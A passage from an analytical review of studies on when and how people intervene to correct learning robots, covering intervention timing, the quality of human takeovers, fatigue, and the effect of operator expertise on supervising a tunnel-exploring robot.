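People intervened about 30 to 40 percent of the time, so the rule that always predicts no intervention would have been right 60 to 70 percent of the time. The neural network had only a few attempts to learn from. Neither comparison tests a rival explanation of why people step in, so the study shows that MILE is useful but provides little evidence that people compare single actions. MILE's training also counts every moment under human control as an intervention. If the test did the same, a model could score well by recognising when people were already in control, without predicting when they took over.

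Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model uses only the current situation. It can't represent someone who watches a recoverable mistake develop before deciding to take over.

### Seven features of the Yale robot's motion

Wang and colleagues used the 3,585 corrections in the enlarged Yale dataset to study which aspects of a robot's motion prompt people to correct it. They described each moment with seven features:

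1. how well the robot's velocity matched a smooth path to the goal
2. how far it was from where that path would have taken it
3. how directly it was heading for the goal
4. how steadily it kept its direction
5. how clearly its motion had revealed the goal so far
6. how far it was from the goal
7. how much its latest movement had reduced the efficiency of its path.

The researchers call the seventh feature Boltzmann optimality, after the Boltzmann-rational model. It adds the distance the robot has travelled to the shortest distance remaining, and compares this total from one moment to the next. The total stays the same if the robot heads straight for the goal. If the robot moves 2 centimetres but gets only 1 centimetre closer, the total grows by 1 centimetre and the score falls.

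A neural network used the seven features to estimate, for each moment, the probability that the person would have stepped in by then. Wang and colleagues compared it with the same kind of network using only the seventh feature. They trained and tested each version on 200 random divisions of the data and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses.

The network with all seven features had the higher F1 score throughout, and it estimated more accurately how many motions people would correct. It also better predicted when people would make a correction, except when the researchers included only corrections from the first 70 percent of the motion. The paper presents these scores in charts, without exact values.

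The researchers removed one feature at a time to find out which ones mattered. A dash in the table means they reported no notable effect on the F1 score.

| Feature removed | Corrections in the first 70% of the motion | First 80% | First 90% | All corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann optimality | – | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Heading directly for the goal | – | Worse | Worse | – |
| Velocity matching a smooth path | – | Worse | – | – |
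| Keeping a steady direction | – | – | – | Worse |
| Distance from the goal | Better | Better | Better | – |

Removing any single feature had no drastic effect. Optimality was the most consistently useful feature, but the results suggest that efficiency alone doesn't explain when people step in.

They also don't show that people are irrational. One network had seven features and the other had only one, so the first had an advantage regardless of how people behaved. The single feature was also poorly suited to this task, because it hardly changes when the robot is heading for a spot slightly off target and its path stays almost perfectly efficient until the last few centimetres. A rational person might also wait, because moving the arm late was enough to save the placement. A fairer test would give both networks all seven features but require one of them to combine the features into a single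 reward and follow the Boltzmann formula.

Another weakness is that the network received the features of the entire planned motion. When a person stepped in, the researchers filled in the rest of the path the robot would have taken. The network could therefore recognise a failing attempt from the end of the plan, which the person had not seen when deciding whether to step in. This makes the network less convincing as a model of how people decide.

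Wang and colleagues also conclude that people's decisions depend on the history of the motion, not just on the current moment. But both networks were given the history, so comparing them doesn't test this. Testing it would require a third network given only the current moment.

In Wang's study of temporal preferences, most corrections came very late. Only 6.5 percent came in the first 70 percent of the motion, and 876 came in the first 90 percent, which leaves about three quarters in the last tenth. This makes it easy to predict the time of a correction accurately. The motions lasted about 15 seconds, so always guessing the final moment would be within about 1.5 seconds for three out of four corrections.

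It also limits how much a robot can learn from timing. Wang and colleagues tested whether the timing of a correction helps identify the right hole before the person has finished moving the arm. For corrections in the first 90 percent of the motion, combining the timing with where the person grabbed the arm and how they first moved it worked better than using either alone. When the researchers included the last tenth, adding the timing made the guesses worse. They had set the weight on timing using corrections from the first 80 percent, so a lower weight might have avoided the problem. Once the person had let go, the arm's position identified the hole so well that timing added nothing.

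### A steady fall or a peak and a drop

The seven-feature network predicts when people step in but doesn't describe how their opinion of the robot changes beforehand. Wang compared two possibilities. In the first, the value a person sees in the robot's behaviour falls steadily until they step in. In the second, the value rises at first because the robot seems to be doing well, then drops.

Each possibility implies a series of preferences. Suppose someone steps in just after the fourth of four moments. If value falls steadily, they prefer each moment to the next. If value peaks at the third moment, they prefer the second to the first, and the third to both the second and the fourth. Wang trained a neural network to assign values that fit such preferences. Because nobody can observe the peak, the procedure alternated between estimating its position in each motion and retraining the network.

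Wang then tested the learned values in two ways, on the 876 corrections from the first 90 percent of the motion. One test was to identify the person's goal, and the other was to forecast how many seconds remained before they stepped in. Lower is better for both measures:

| Assumption about value | Error in identifying the goal (Kullback–Leibler divergence) | Error in forecasting the correction |
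|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Peaks, then drops | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

The steady-fall version did better on both tests, but the difference in forecasting is only 0.17 seconds, less than two of the recording's time steps, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for identifying the goal overlap slightly. The peak version also has to estimate an extra unknown for every motion. It may have done worse because 876 corrections are too few to estimate these unknowns well, rather than because people's opinions never peak.

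The training procedure required the values to fall before every correction, so the fall isn't a finding about people. The values could also be falling partly because time is passing. All the motions in the forecasting test ended in a correction, so elapsed time alone could help predict how soon it would come. Wang found that shuffling the order of the values made the forecasts worse, but shuffling would also remove any information about elapsed time. The goal test rules out the possibility that the values reflect only elapsed time, which would give every possible goal the same score. Applying the learned values to motions that nobody corrected would show how much of the fall depends on the robot doing something wrong.

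The 876 corrections are also unusual because most people waited longer to step in. In the original 60-person data, about 6 percent of corrections were unnecessary. If that rate holds for all 3,585 corrections, about 225 were unnecessary, and if most of those came early, they could make up as much as a quarter of Wang's sample. The steady fall may therefore come partly from people who grabbed the arm while it was on course to succeed.

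Wang also adapted MILE to learn values instead of a policy. The adapted version forecast corrections less accurately than the steady-fall model, and it identified goals less accurately when tested only on people who weren't in the training data. This is weak evidence against the original MILE, because the adaptation changed how MILE represents both the person and the robot.

### When the robot loses ground

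The Yale robot followed a smooth plan to the end, even when it was heading for the wrong hole. A robot that learns by trial and error can also get stuck or undo its own progress. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded how people supervise such robots. Eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks (Lift, Can and Square). This produced 24 training runs with about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 time steps. Participants watched the arm through two camera views and could take over with a 3D mouse.

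To judge the robot's behaviour, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task. They also trained a value function, which estimates how close a situation is to success. For these tasks, the value is roughly 0.99 raised to the number of steps left if the task is done perfectly. The value is about 0.82 when the robot is 20 steps from success and about 0.37 when it is 100 steps away.

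The researchers first compared the robot's action with the best available action at each moment. The difference was almost the same whether or not people took over. Recent progress distinguished takeovers from other moments much better. For all eight participants, progress had often stalled or reversed before they took over.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a rule:

progress = value now − value k steps ago

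P(step in) = α if progress is below δ, and β otherwise

They used k = 9, δ = −0.158, α = 0.599 and β = 0.377. Suppose the value was 0.70 nine steps ago. If it is now 0.50, progress is −0.20, which is below δ, so the chance of stepping in is 59.9 percent. If it is now 0.60, progress is −0.10, which is above δ, so the chance is 37.7 percent. The chance is the same if the robot has stood still, since progress is then 0.

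The researchers describe the rule as detecting stalled progress. But because δ is negative, the rule treats a robot that has stopped moving the same as one that is doing well. To trigger the higher probability, the robot has to move much further from success. A fall from 0.70 to 0.50 means going from about 35 steps away to about 69, in only nine steps. People may well respond to standstills too, but the fitted rule doesn't represent this.

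The researchers also tested how well the rule predicts when people intervene. They compared it with a rule based on the quality of the current action and with random interventions as frequent as the real ones. The table converts their results into counts for 1,000 moments. People would have intervened at about 84 of them.

| Rule | Moments it picks out | Real interventions among them |
|---|---|---|
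| Recent progress | 290 | 51 |
| Quality of the current action | 331 | 38 |
| Random | 84 | 7 |

The progress rule finds more of the real interventions than the action rule and raises fewer false alarms, but more than 80% of the moments it flags are still false alarms. Some of these may be near misses, where the person stepped in slightly later. The action rule also does better than chance, so action quality is also relevant.

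The comparison between the two is also uneven, because one covers nine steps and the other only one. One wasted step lowers the value by about 1 percent, which is hard to detect in a learned estimate, while nine lower it by almost 9 percent. In a simulator where each action has a definite outcome, a drop in value over nine steps results from poor actions during those steps. The finding therefore suggests that people still judge actions, but over a longer period.

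Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, assume that a person steps in when the total error over a recent window, such as 30 steps, exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the person would step in after 21 steps with an error of 0.1 each, or immediately after one error of 3. They didn't test this rule against the timing of real interventions. But when people supervised their simulated cars, some failed to react in time, and others saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the car would recover. Sometimes they took over too late to prevent a crash.

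When supervisors step in late, an algorithm has trouble telling which actions led to the intervention. Zhu and colleagues tried treating all 30 steps before an intervention as bad, but this worked poorly, probably because some of those steps were fine. In their method, supervisors instead rate how late they were on a four-point scale, from stepping in at a minor mistake to stepping in too late to prevent a crash. The algorithm then learns which situations tend to lead to interventions. On a simulated highway, cars trained this way crashed or left the road in 34 percent of drives, compared with 85 percent for HG-DAgger. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' ratings with less accurate ones, the figure rose from 34 to 58 percent.

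The instructions given to participants in the Washington study may have contributed to the link between progress and takeovers. According to the paper, participants stepped in when they judged the robot's behaviour unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. If the researchers explained the task in those terms, participants were partly following instructions. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, novices reported relying on clear signs such as the robot stopping or failing to make progress, which gives the link some separate support.

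The Yale results seem to conflict with this, because leaving out the robot's distance from the goal improved predictions there. But a Yale robot about to fail usually kept moving steadily towards the board, so its distance from the board gave little warning. By contrast, people who supervise a learning robot can see it get stuck. What prompts people to step in may therefore depend on how the robot tends to fail, and a rule fitted to one kind of robot may not work for another.

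### How good the takeovers were

The Washington data also provide a test of the assumption that a correction is a near-optimal improvement for the effort it takes. Teegavarapu and colleagues used the value function to compare each human action during a takeover with what the robot would have done. The human action was better in between 51.8 percent of cases, barely more than half, and 69.9 percent.

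The researchers also estimated how long the task would take after each action, relative to the best possible action in the same situation. On average, the task would take 3.16 times as long after takeover actions and 1.91 times as long after demonstration actions. Every participant did worse in takeovers than in demonstrations. About 83 percent of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30.1 percent left the robot further from success than it was when the person took over.

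Part of the difference may arise because people taking over have to start from whatever position the robot has reached, whereas in a demonstration they control the arm from the start and can avoid awkward positions. After taking over, they may have to back away from an object before trying to grasp it again, which can look at first like losing progress.

The value function's scores may also be biased, because it learned from a policy that had found one good way to do each task, and some tasks have several. A person might grasp an object from the left when the policy always grasps it from the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that human corrections often differed from what the robot eventually learned to do, and they attribute this more to different solutions than to a difference in skill. If so, some takeovers that scored badly were reasonable attempts to do the task another way. Comparing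 success rates after takeovers with those of similar attempts that the robot continued alone would avoid relying on the value function.

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found a different reason not to assume human actions are optimal. In 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative Chinese knot, people moved consistently when picking up the knot but inconsistently when the task required precision. The researchers' algorithm therefore keeps the robot close to human behaviour where people are consistent and gives it more freedom elsewhere. These were full demonstrations, so the inconsistency isn't just a result of people taking over from the robot in awkward positions. But it doesn't prove that people made mistakes, since there may be several good ways to make a precise movement.

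Teegavarapu and colleagues developed Q-OIL, a learning method that treats takeovers as suggestions. The robot receives a small bonus for actions like the person's, so it tries them more often, but success at the task still determines what it finally learns. The method keeps two estimates of value, one with the bonus and one without. With a single estimate, the bonus would spread to the actions before a takeover, and the robot would learn to repeat the mistakes that made people step in.

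### Simulated people as stand-ins

Researchers often test learning algorithms with simulated people because real supervision is slow and expensive. If the simulated people step in at the wrong moments, the tests may favour the wrong algorithm. To check this, Teegavarapu and colleagues had four real people supervise robots that learned with six algorithms on the Lift and Can tasks, in 48 training runs. They ranked the algorithms by final success rate, then repeated the comparison with three kinds of simulated people.

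The simulated people who followed the progress rule produced the same ranking of methods as the real people (a rank correlation of 1). Those who stepped in at random or in response to single poor actions produced rankings that agreed less well. Random interventions favoured a method that stores human actions alongside the robot's own experience, while interventions based on single actions favoured HG-DAgger.

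If all orders were equally likely, the chance of matching the real ranking of all six algorithms would be 1 in 720, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. But that ranking is based on only eight runs per algorithm. Three of the six algorithms were also closely related: two were versions of Q-OIL, and the third was Q-OIL without the bonus. With different participants, algorithms with similar success rates might have ranked in a different order.

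The simulated people also differed in how often they stepped in. The random ones intervened about as often as real people, at 8.4 percent of moments in the prediction test. With its published settings, the progress rule has at least a 37.7 percent chance of intervening at each step, so a simulated person would take over within three steps on average even when the robot was doing well. If the researchers used these settings in the ranking test, the rule's success may come partly from more frequent interventions, not just better timing.

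They also tuned the rule on human data, choosing the window and threshold that best predicted real interventions. They describe both the tuning data and the prediction test data as held out, so it is unclear whether the two sets were separate. If the two sets overlapped, the rule's advantage over the action rule may be overstated. A stronger test would keep the settings fixed and apply the rule to new people and tasks, preferably with a real robot.

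Even with these weaknesses, the study shows that the choice of simulated person can change which algorithm looks best. In Luo and colleagues' walking simulation, where the expert reacted to single actions, RLIF scored far higher than HG-DAgger. With the four real people in the Washington study, HG-DAgger learned something useful, but RLIF did not learn in the time available. The tasks were different, though, and RLIF might have caught up with more training, since the runs lasted only 8,000 steps for Lift and 12,000 for Can.

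## Effort, fatigue and stopping when the robot is good enough

In the earlier cup example, the robot learned the wrong weight because the person stopped after two pushes. How much a robot can learn from corrections therefore depends on how many corrections people are willing to make and why they stop.

### Silence as a limit on cost

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, developed a learning method for supervisors who accept behaviour that is good enough. As in HG-DAgger, the supervisor takes over only when the robot leaves an acceptable range of behaviour. Within that range, the robot may act differently than the supervisor would, because many tasks have several acceptable solutions.

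Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), gives each action in each situation a cost, and the robot chooses the cheapest action. Every run adds constraints on these costs:

- An uncorrected action must cost no more than a threshold, B.
- The robot's last few actions before a takeover must cost more than B.
- During a takeover, the supervisor's action must cost less than any alternative.

Suppose the limit B is 10, and a car drives 40 centimetres from a wall. The supervisor would have kept 70 centimetres away but does nothing. If the learner estimates the cost of driving at 40 centimetres as 12, training lowers the estimate to 10 and no further. The learner can still give a lower cost to driving 70 centimetres away, whereas a learner that copied uncorrected actions would train the car to stay at 40.

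When the supervisor doesn't intervene, EIL therefore infers that the action's cost is below a limit, but not that the action was the best one. This inference is only as reliable as the supervisor, because EIL also treats faults the supervisor leaves uncorrected as good enough.

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything. They told its expert supervisor to intervene as consistently as possible, based on the risk of a collision and how jerkily the car steered. In a longer version of the paper, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues write that they had trained this supervisor to intervene at about the same level of danger each time. The experiment therefore can't show whether ordinary people have a stable idea of what counts as good enough.

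| Driver | Expert samples needed to avoid collisions | Total samples needed | Jerkiness | Average distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

In simulation, EIL needed the fewest samples of any method. Spencer and colleagues write that the real car confirmed this, but in their figures for the car, HG-DAgger, which learns only from takeovers, needed fewer. EIL's use of the uncorrected driving made the ride smoother. In the last column, the human driver kept much further from obstacles than the trained cars did, which suggests how far "good enough" can be from what a person would do. Some of that gap may reflect limits on what the cars could learn rather than what the expert was willing to accept.

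In the longer paper, the researchers also studied inconsistent supervision by replacing the human with a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations. The learner's performance stopped improving at a lower level. The researchers suggest that a novice might have a similar effect, but they didn't test any.

If fatigue makes people less consistent, they won't necessarily make fewer corrections. When Schmittle and colleagues added random errors to their simulated teacher's judgement, the number of corrections rose, because the car learned less from each one.

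### Teaching robots by chat

In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024), participants decided for themselves when a robot had succeeded. The 35 participants, none of them researchers or engineers, taught five kinds of robot a total of 78 tasks, such as getting a robot dog to sit down and give a high five.

Participants typed an instruction into a chat window. Google's PaLM 2 language model turned this into code that scored possible motions, and a planner moved a simulated robot to get a high score. The participant watched the result and either typed a correction or marked the session as a success. If the robot hadn't succeeded after seven rounds, the session counted as a failure. A typical round took about a minute, most of which people spent watching the robot.

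The researchers then trained two improved models on the successful sessions. LMPC-Skip learned to immediately produce the code the person finally accepted. LMPC-Rollouts learned to predict the rest of the conversation, including what the person would type next. Before each reply, it generates eight possible continuations, finds the one that reaches success in the fewest rounds, and uses its first reply.

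The table gives the results for 27 tasks that the models had not trained on. The third column is calculated from the published success rates.

| Model | Sessions that succeeded | Succeeded on the first instruction | Succeeded after corrections, out of sessions that needed them | Messages per successful session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PaLM 2 | 39.4% | 17.5% | 27% | 2.4 |
| LMPC-Skip | 59.4% | 41.7% | 31% | 1.6 |
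| LMPC-Rollouts | 66.3% | 34.8% | 48% | 1.9 |

People made about 1.4 corrections per successful session with the original model and 0.9 with LMPC-Rollouts. Liang and colleagues describe a drop in corrections from 2.4 to 1.9, but those figures include the first instruction. About half of the successful sessions with LMPC-Rollouts needed no correction.

These averages also leave out failed sessions, so a model can have a low average without responding well to correction. LMPC-Skip needed the fewest messages per success because it was often right the first time. When it was wrong, corrections led to success much less often than with LMPC-Rollouts. In a small test on real robots, LMPC-Rollouts raised the success rate from 54 to 75 percent, while the average number of messages per success stayed at 2.9.

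Failed sessions lasted an average of five or six rounds of the seven allowed, so some people gave up early. People who kept trying longer in failed sessions tended to succeed slightly more often overall.

With the original model, 61 percent of the sessions on new tasks ended in failure. An algorithm that took the end of corrections as approval would have wrongly counted all of those failed sessions as approved. The chat system avoided this problem by asking people whether the robot had succeeded. Someone who just stops pushing a robot arm doesn't provide that information.

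### Good teaching or low standards?

A small number of corrections might reflect low standards instead of good teaching, because the same person taught and judged the robot. Someone who accepted a clumsy high five after one correction would look like an efficient teacher. Participants also had to complete ten sessions a day, which gave them a reason to finish each one quickly.

Low standards alone can't explain why LMPC-Rollouts did better than the original model. The researchers assigned models at random and didn't tell participants which one they were using, so a lenient person would have been lenient with both. Participants were also quite critical, rating only 18 percent of the original model's replies to corrections as good and 27 percent of LMPC-Rollouts', although these ratings were optional and people may have skipped some.

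But judges' standards can still affect how much improvement they record. Suppose the original model gets the dog's paw halfway to the right height and the new model gets it three quarters of the way. A strict judge would reject both and a very lenient one would accept both, so only a judge with a standard in between would record an improvement.

Low standards could also have influenced the training, because the models learned only from sessions that participants had marked as successful. The researchers identified top users by how often they reported success, with more weight on difficult tasks, so someone who accepted poor results on hard tasks could have qualified. The researchers then had the models respond to every user as if that person were a top user.

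Some evidence suggests that top users really were better teachers. When the researchers removed the top-user label in a test with two of the robots, LMPC-Rollouts' success rate on new tasks fell by 10.5 percentage points. With the label, the model improved on the original by 19 points among the other users and 26 points among the top users. The other users applied their own standards, so the model had probably not just learned from the top users how to satisfy lenient people.

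The researchers also found that top users wrote kinder messages, and suggest this may be a sign of patience. These users may equally have been easier to please. Asking other people to judge the final motions, without knowing who had taught each one, would help settle the question.

### When a correction can't express the whole wish

People with high standards may also fail to get what they want, because a single correction shows only part of it. Zhang and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, asked 26 Berkeley students to correct a robot arm carrying a cup. The cup had to stay low, remain over the table and avoid a laptop. Participants chose one point on the arm's path and moved the arm by hand to where it should have been. The robot then had to infer how to change the rest of the path.

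Zhang and Dragan compared two ways of doing this. Suppose a path has five points and someone raises the middle one by 10 centimetres:

| Method | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the corrected point | 0 | 0 | 10 cm | 0 | 0 |
| Spread the change along the path | 0 | 5 cm | 10 cm | 5 cm | 0 |

Both methods find the smallest change to the robot's path that makes it pass through the corrected point and keeps its ends fixed, but they measure size differently. The first sums the squared changes in position, while the second sums the squared differences between neighbouring changes, which penalises sudden jumps. If the robot's height feature adds up the height at every point, the same correction changes it by 10 centimetres with the first method and 20 with the second. At the same learning rate, the one-line rule would therefore change the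 weight on height twice as much with the second method.

After each correction, participants rated how well the resulting path matched what they had in mind. They gave significantly higher ratings when the robot spread the change along the path. They also felt less need to keep correcting the robot, although they found the arm no easier to move. So how much people feel they need to correct a robot depends partly on how it interprets their corrections.

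In Zhang and Dragan's simulations, spreading the change worked well in uncluttered scenes, but among many objects it could move parts of the path that were already right. The robot then learned something the person hadn't intended.

People's ratings also didn't always match how much the robot learned. In half of the conditions, participants could correct any point on the path, and in the others they were told to correct the point where it was most wrong. The robot learned better when people chose freely, but people rated those corrected paths lower. Someone who judges a robot by how well each correction turns out might therefore stop correcting it at the wrong time.

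As in other Berkeley studies, the researchers showed participants the ideal path instead of letting them choose their own. Participants could make up to five corrections with each method and could stop earlier only if the robot's path looked exactly right. The study therefore measures how well a correction conveys the path a person has in mind, but not how far from that path the robot could be before people would object.

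### Workload in a two-hour session

Someone who supervises a robot for hours may also get tired. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how hard people found the work during two-hour sessions. They analysed data from 14 people with little experience of robots. Each person used a 3D mouse to correct a robot arm as it either put a can in a cupboard or scooped almonds into a bag.

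Participants tried two ways of correcting the robot. With HG-DAgger, they took full control when they stepped in. With BlenDAgger, the robot carried out a mixture of the person's command and its own:

executed action = (1 − α) × person's action + α × robot's action

The robot's share, α, shrinks when the person pushes the mouse harder, when the person's and the robot's actions point in different directions, or when the situation is unlike the robot's training data. It averaged 0.57 while participants intervened.

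Participants completed four sets of five trials, covering both methods and two versions of the robot's policy. After each set, they answered questions about their workload and willingness to intervene. With BlenDAgger, they finished successful trials faster and spent fewer time steps intervening, but their workload and willingness to intervene did not clearly differ between the methods.

The researchers report these comparisons as Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely the data are if the methods differ than if they don't. The factors were 0.54 for workload and 0.60 for willingness. Both slightly favor no difference, but the researchers treat anything between about 0.33 and 3 as inconclusive. Intervening less might make the work easier, but 14 people were too few to tell.

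Smith and colleagues compare the methods but don't report how the answers changed from the first set to the fourth, so the study doesn't show whether people got tired. They varied the order of the methods between participants, which keeps fatigue from favouring one method, but each method's average then mixes early and late answers and hides any effect of fatigue. Sorting the same answers by when they were given would show whether workload rose and willingness fell.

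On the almond task, training on participants' HG-DAgger corrections reduced the robot's rate of full success to zero. Smith and colleagues attribute the weaker results from participants' data to inexperience. Comparing robots trained on early corrections with robots trained on late ones could show whether tiredness also played a part.

The chat study probably put less strain on people each day. Ten sessions would have taken about 45 minutes, based on the typical length of a session with each robot. Liang and colleagues report that participants' performance changed little over time, but improvement from practice could have hidden a loss of interest.

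### Fewer takeovers as the robot improves

In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) followed people who supervised robots through four rounds of training on eight tasks, including making breakfast bowls and packing books into storage. In each round, a person watched 25 attempts and took over when necessary, and the researchers then retrained the robot. In the two simulated tasks, the person decided when to step in but a program carried out the correction.

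Between the first and fourth rounds, the average number of takeovers per attempt fell by 63 percent, and the time people spent in control fell by 72 percent. The robots' average success rate without supervision rose from 26 percent before the corrections to 94 percent afterwards.

In a separate study, three operators with different amounts of experience each trained a robot to hang up a mug. Ai and colleagues report the share of time each operator was in control, but their later figures also include the earlier rounds. The last column removes the first round, assuming that all rounds lasted equally long.

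| Operator | First round | All three rounds combined | Second and third rounds, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.1% | 11.8% | 10% |
| B | 34.6% | 19.9% | 13% |
| C | 16.4% | 14.7% | 14% |

Operator B was in control about twice as much as the others at first but ended up close to them. B may have started with stricter standards, or may have taken longer to make each correction and then got faster with practice. Each operator's robot also learned from that operator's corrections, so the three robots may have improved by different amounts.

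These figures cover only the time people spent in control. Operators also had to watch the robot the rest of the time, and Ai and colleagues leave measuring total operator time to future work. On the four longest tasks, an attempt took about 83 seconds on average, so supervising 100 attempts meant watching for more than two hours, even if the person rarely intervened.

### Telling the causes apart

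Leaving aside unnecessary corrections, a person makes fewer corrections when the robot fails less often or when the person corrects a smaller share of its failures. Suppose a robot fails 20 times and its supervisor corrects 18 of the failures. If the supervisor later makes only 6 corrections, the robot may be failing about 7 times, with the supervisor still correcting about 90% of failures. Or the robot may still be failing 20 times, with the supervisor leaving 14 failures uncorrected. Fatigue, lost interest and lower standards could all lead a supervisor to leave more failures uncorrected.

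The I3L results fit the explanation that the robot got better. Ai and colleagues report how often the robot succeeded alone on the two simulated tasks. Between the policies that people supervised in the first and fourth rounds, its failure rate fell from 60 to 18 percent on one task and from 47 to 12 percent on the other. These are drops of about 70 and 75 percent, while takeovers fell 63 percent across all eight tasks. If people had begun to let more failures go, takeovers should have fallen faster than failures. The comparison is rough, because one attempt can include several takeovers and the figures cover different sets of tasks.

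Studies in which the robot stays the same can rule out this explanation. The Yale robot never learned, and people missed fewer of its failures in the second half of the session. In the steering studies, people who received no advice labelled the same prerecorded drives four or five times, and their average accuracy hardly changed. Neither result suggests that people got tired, but practice could have made up for some fatigue.

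None of these studies separates fatigue from lost interest or a lower standard. An experiment could do so by keeping the robot's failure rate constant for several hours and giving some people a break and others a larger bonus. A break should help people who are tired, and a bonus should help those who have lost interest. The bonus might also make tired people try harder, though. The researchers could then show people the failures they had left uncorrected and ask whether each one was acceptable. People whose standards had dropped would accept more of the late failures than of similar early ones.

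The I3L recordings could provide an easier first test, because the robot stayed the same during each round of 25 attempts. If people left more failures uncorrected towards the end of a round, it could not be because the robot had improved.

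## Novices and experts supervising a tunnel-exploring robot

How long people let a robot struggle may also depend on how much they know about robots. Yanran Jiang and colleagues, at the Australian research agency CSIRO and Monash University, studied this in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. Twenty-seven staff and PhD students watched a simulated robot on tracks explore four unknown tunnels. They saw the robot's planned route, the view from its cameras and a 3D map that grew as it moved. The aim was to explore as much of each tunnel as possible within a time limit.

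Participants could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. Everyone watched the same recording up to that moment, so differences in timing came from the participants, not the robot. Placing the waypoint ended the scenario. The researchers later ran the simulation forward from there to see how much more of the tunnel the robot would have explored.

Each recording contained some delays and one failure that the researchers had designed to require help:

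| Tunnel | Earlier difficulties | Designed failure | Did human help generally increase the area covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An intersection and obstacles | Gets stuck in a narrow tunnel | Yes |
| 2 | Hesitates at an intersection, explores a U-turn | Gets stuck at a dead end | Yes |
| 3 | A U-turn and an intersection | Takes a long tunnel it has already explored instead of a short new one | No |
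| 4 | Struggles with a slope and tries again | Gets stuck near an obstacle | Yes |

After the study, the researchers grouped participants by their self-reported experience. The 11 novices had little or no experience with AI, robotics or similar simulations. The 11 intermediates knew something about AI and robotics but were new to this simulator. The five experienced participants had used the simulator for one to five years.

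### Novices stepped in earlier

Jiang and colleagues measured when people stepped in relative to the moment the robot had been stuck at the designed failure for ten seconds. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than both other groups, who waited until closer to the failure. The published analysis implies that novices were, on average, at most about 70 seconds earlier than everyone else. The standard deviation among people in the same group watching the same tunnel was about 110 seconds, so the groups overlapped a lot.

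Expertise accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in timing once the effect of the tunnel was set aside (partial eta squared = 0.10). The equivalent figure for the tunnel was 31 percent, so what the robot was doing mattered more than the supervisor's expertise.

The evidence for a difference between novices and experts is also weaker than its p-value of 0.006 suggests. The researchers appear to have treated the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four. If lasting differences between people accounted for a fifth or more of the unexplained variation, a test that allowed for them would no longer find a significant effect of expertise.

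Jiang and colleagues also report that novices' timing varied less than experts', but the check for unequal variation that they ran before the main analysis found no significant difference between the groups.

The reasons participants gave for stepping in help explain the timing. Novices mentioned the robot stopping, getting stuck near a wall, or going back over ground it had already explored. The experienced participant who described giving the robot time eventually stepped in because it was navigating inefficiently. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes found its own way out. The recordings included several delays before the designed failure, so anyone reacting to the first clear halt would often have stepped in early.

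### Where people sent the robot

Most participants, whatever their experience, placed their waypoint close to the robot. Experienced participants placed theirs more consistently and pointed the robot away from the failure. Novices and intermediates often pointed it in an unhelpful direction, and in tunnel 1 they sent it into the narrow tunnel where it would get stuck.

The effect of expertise on placement was small (a partial eta squared of 0.07) and only just significant. If the analysis had allowed for each person placing four waypoints, the p-value would have been about 0.05 at best. The reported test found no sign that the effect differed between tunnels, but the sums of squares printed beside it imply a clear difference. If the sums are right, experience improved waypoint placement much more in some tunnels than in others.

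The robot covered more ground after help from experienced and intermediate participants than after help from novices or when left alone. Novices' help made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone, and some of their waypoints reduced the area it covered. The robot seems to have run alone only once per tunnel, because 108 of the 112 runs analyzed involved participants. The comparisons between pairs of groups also need caution because some of their p-values for timing, placement and coverage are smaller than the overall test allows.

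These results don't show whether novices did worse because of when they stepped in or where they sent the robot. An early waypoint leaves more time to explore, but it can also interrupt a robot that was about to recover. The researchers could separate the two by pausing the recordings at fixed moments and asking everyone to place a waypoint. If novices' waypoints still led to less coverage, the cause would be where they sent the robot rather than their timing.

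### What counts as good timing

Stepping in close to the designed failure isn't necessarily better, because the person who designed the scenarios set the baseline. People who stepped in near that point may just have thought about the robot as its designers did.

People may wait to intervene because they know how well the robot recovers or because they tolerate wasted time. Someone who knows the robot well should wait through delays it can overcome and step in promptly when it is stuck, while someone who just tolerates wasted time should wait in both cases. The recordings contained both kinds of trouble, so comparing how people responded to each could help distinguish these explanations.

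One experienced participant supported the first explanation, saying after tunnel 2 that the robot would probably have returned to an efficient route if they had been more patient. But the intermediates also waited, although they had never used the simulator. Their patience can't have come from familiarity with this robot, but it might have come from general knowledge of robots.

The study's rules could also have affected when people stepped in. People could step in only once per tunnel, so anyone who expected worse trouble later had a reason to save their waypoint. Experienced participants may have been better at anticipating such trouble. Stepping in also ended the scenario, which gave bored participants a reason to act early.

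It also meant that participants never saw whether their waypoint worked or whether the robot would have recovered without it. One novice concluded after tunnel 1 that they should have stepped in sooner, and in tunnel 2 reported doing so as soon as the robot's difficulty continued. This moved the novice further from the experienced participants' approach. In ordinary use, watching a robot free itself a few times might teach people to wait.

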